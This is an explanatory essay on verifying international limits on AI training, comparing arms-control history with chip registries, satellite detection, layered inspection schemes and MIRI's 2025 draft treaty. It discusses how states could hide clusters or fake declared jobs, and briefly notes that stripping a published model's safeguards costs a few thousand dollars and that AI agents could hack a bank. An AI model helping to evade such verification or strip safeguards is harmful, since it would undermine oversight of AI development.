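The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators counted launchers. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Both then fitted more warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing within the limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a 1963 treaty had allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

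The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's bases. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) records that when the Soviets destroyed the last of their 654 SS-20 missiles, the American and Soviet team leaders signed the inspection report together. For 13 years, inspectors could also wait outside a former missile factory and weigh or sometimes x-ray any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile, but could not go inside the factory.

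*Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that inspections also needed the consent of the allied countries where the superpowers had based missiles. An AI agreement would likewise need the consent of countries that host American and Chinese data centres. The INF inspections ended in 2001. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. The United States withdrew in 2019.

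The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long monitored a civilian industry. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency keeps accounts of it and inspects the plants. It also takes environmental samples and studies satellite images, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Scher and colleagues cite more than 700 monitored facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, partly because of intelligence from other countries. North Korea refused and later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had noticed the problem in time, but other governments failed to stop the country from testing a bomb in 2006.

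The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors because the American and Soviet negotiators deleted on-site checks from a British draft, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). American officials doubted that Moscow would accept inspectors, and their negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement", as Cross (2021) reports. The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its germ-weapons programme a few months before it signed the convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and no other country had a right to inspect the site.

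Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. AI has something in common with both missiles and biological weapons. Training a frontier model takes a large site full of specialised equipment, but running a copied model takes far less, and the equipment has many innocent uses.

### Why proposals count chips

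Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A frontier developer must also put thousands of chips together in one place, which takes a lot of power and cooling. However, the American chip curbs could make a later agreement harder to check by pushing China towards a separate supply chain.

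The size of a site determines how long a training run takes:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2023, can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, but 4 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic figure because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, in about 29 days. A thousand chips would need about 289 days. A government that wants to cheat must therefore hide either a site that draws about 10 megawatts for about a month or a smaller one for most of a year.

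Better training methods make hiding easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, an ability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would soon need only a small cluster:

| Years later | FLOP for the same ability | Chips for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,111 |
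| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 370 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 41 |

If governments kept the limit at 10²⁵, then after three years developers could legally build a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. If governments lowered the limit every year, they would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was worth about two years of average progress. All this assumes that researchers remain free to look for better methods, so some proposals would restrict research too.

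### Finding the chips

A registry would track each new chip by serial number from the factory to the data centre. If a buyer secretly resold chips, inspectors would find them missing. The method needs no new technology, but it would not cover chips that left the factory before the registry began, and smugglers could steal others in transit. Owners might also report working chips as broken.

Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but roughly a million. If each of those remaining chips matched an H100 and someone gathered them in one place, they could perform in about two weeks as many operations as Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. That is a worst case, since the missing chips probably have many small owners and a single site for them would draw about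 a gigawatt.

Timing a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server could also help to prove where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. However, a determined owner might extract the chip's secret key and let another device answer for it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the method as novel and non-invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. It suggests that using such checks to enforce export controls would also test them for a future agreement. This makes technical sense but is diplomatically awkward. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed location tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged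 "backdoors" in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied the allegation.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites are easier to detect because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

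These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though intelligence agencies may be able to find more than the public research suggests. In the table above, a cluster that could repeat the original run in a month needs fewer than 10,000 chips within the first year.

### Checking what the chips do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no technical obstacle to starting data centre inspections now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so inspectors could require slow connections at any site whose operator claims only to run models. Researchers are learning to train over slower connections, which would weaken this check.

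In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six "layers" of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. They focus on computing work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

The first layer uses security features inside the chips. A chip could start only with approved software, then keep a record of its work that the owner could not alter. This would give the most precise evidence, but the rivals would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and many existing chips might need replacing. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress by late 2025.

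The second layer would put a device on the cables between chips to copy the traffic and compare it with what the operator declared. Both countries could examine the device beforehand, and engineers could add it to chips already in use. The strongest versions would still need new hardware around the chips.

The third layer combines sensors with spot checks. A company declares every job its chips ran in a month, and inspectors rerun a random sample on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the company faked 1 per cent of the jobs, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Power meters help to show whether the list is complete. If the declared jobs account for only 80 per cent of the computing that the chips appear to have done, the company has to explain the rest. A cheating company could claim that its software was inefficient, or design fake jobs that pass the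 rerun. Baker and colleagues list both problems as unsolved.

The other layers of verification are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could begin using them soon. A secret AI project needs engineers, and some of them may fear the system they are building enough to report it. But the Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the first senior scientist to expose it, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected only in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the ban on such weapons. It could be even harder to get information from a small AI team in a military laboratory.

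Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit spies without a rival's consent. But they may be unable to share their evidence, and they can be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. There would be the same reasons to doubt an accusation of secret AI training.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so together they would give a wide margin of safety. This is plausible for data centres that inspectors know about, but the technical devices can monitor only the chips they are attached to. Detecting a hidden site with them would require a complete register of chips. Without one, inspectors would have to rely on informants and spies. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that people could circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed,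 and many of the devices do not yet exist.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025 that combines most of these methods. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. The treaty would work as follows:

1. Governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of an older model may use up to 10²³.
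2. Within 120 days, governments register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register.
3. Inspectors watch the declared sites continuously, and new chips go straight from monitored factories to monitored data centres.
4. Governments restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or chips more efficient. Inspectors interview researchers and track where they work.
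5. Members may respond to violations with sanctions. As a last resort, they may sabotage or bomb a data centre.

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to fit the training limits. Assuming faster low-precision arithmetic, they estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But if training efficiency tripled every year, after three years the same cluster could match the ability of a 10²⁴ run in about 27 days. The plan therefore depends on its ban on research.

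The research ban is also the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could keep track of many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking approved training runs for forbidden methods. Anyone breaking the ban would want to use the monitored clusters because most of the compute is there. But inspectors would not see work done in a small secret data centre, and a researcher can memorize a new algorithm and take it out of the laboratory.

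A training limit low enough to satisfy people who fear current models is much harder to police than one that mainly constrains future models. A developer with a thousand chips could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, at a site that satellites would probably miss. Other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching that level would take about 289 days with 100,000 H100s, and a site of that size is difficult to conceal. But the higher limit would also allow training runs that use twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

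The draft's rule on surprise inspections looks like a mistake. Governments would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the executive council agreed unanimously. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, though no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A defender of the draft could reply that blocking an inspection would look like an admission of guilt, and that both countries would keep spying anyway.

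Enforcement against the two leading members would be weaker still. The draft asks governments not to treat a justified strike on a data centre as a provocation, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China complying if the data centre were its own. The threat of a strike, like the sabotage proposed by Hendrycks and his colleagues, is more credible against smaller countries. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might install kill switches in each other's data centres to make leaving harder, but these switches would be an obvious target for hackers.

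Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would end the United States' lead, give up some benefits of AI and risk leaking secrets. They also accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but think a few people controlling a superintelligence would threaten freedom more. Nobody has signed the treaty, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist.

They therefore describe a gradual route that starts with declarations and shared information, then adds secure lines between officials. Washington and Beijing announced one such line in September 2026. The next step would be advance notice of large training runs, which would give both governments some practice in checking each other's claims before they had to rely on them.

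### Secrets, published weights and limits on use

Inspectors who can examine a training run might also steal the model's weights, training code or data. The weights can fit on a few hard drives, and the code and data are among a company's most valuable secrets. In 1999 American officials admitted that their spies had worked among the United Nations' weapons inspectors in Iraq, so China would have reason to be suspicious. MIRI's draft lets inspectors study code and data under supervision but forbids them to take storage devices away. Baker and colleagues would prefer that trusted machines analyse the records confidentially.

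Military data centres are a harder case. MIRI's draft treaty allows for less physical inspection of sensitive sites and more automated checks. This might persuade armed forces to accept the treaty, but it would also limit inspectors' access where a government has the strongest motive and the best means to cheat.

Most of these controls would not work on models whose weights have been published. A limit on training does not affect a capable model that people have already downloaded. MIRI's draft would restrict only large changes to such a model, and small changes can also be dangerous. The House committees estimate that removing one Chinese model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $3,000 buys 1,200 hours, or about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Governments would therefore have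 to stop developers from publishing the weights of capable models.

Limits on use are harder to check than limits on training, because the same chips and the same model can do harmless or dangerous work. A data centre that runs software-writing tools for customers might also run a group of AI agents that are hacking a bank. To distinguish the two, inspectors would need to know what users asked for and what the agents did, which would expose a huge amount of private and commercial information. AI companies already monitor some of this activity, for example to catch people who want help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive and warn that it could become less reliable as models improve.

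Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks similar to serving customers. A company could also use a finished model to design its successor without starting a large training run. Checks on chips might miss this work, which a limit on recursive self-improvement would have to cover.

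Promises about military use, such as the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, are even harder to verify. A chip's records might show that an army had run a targeting model, but not whether an officer had considered the model's recommendation before approving it.
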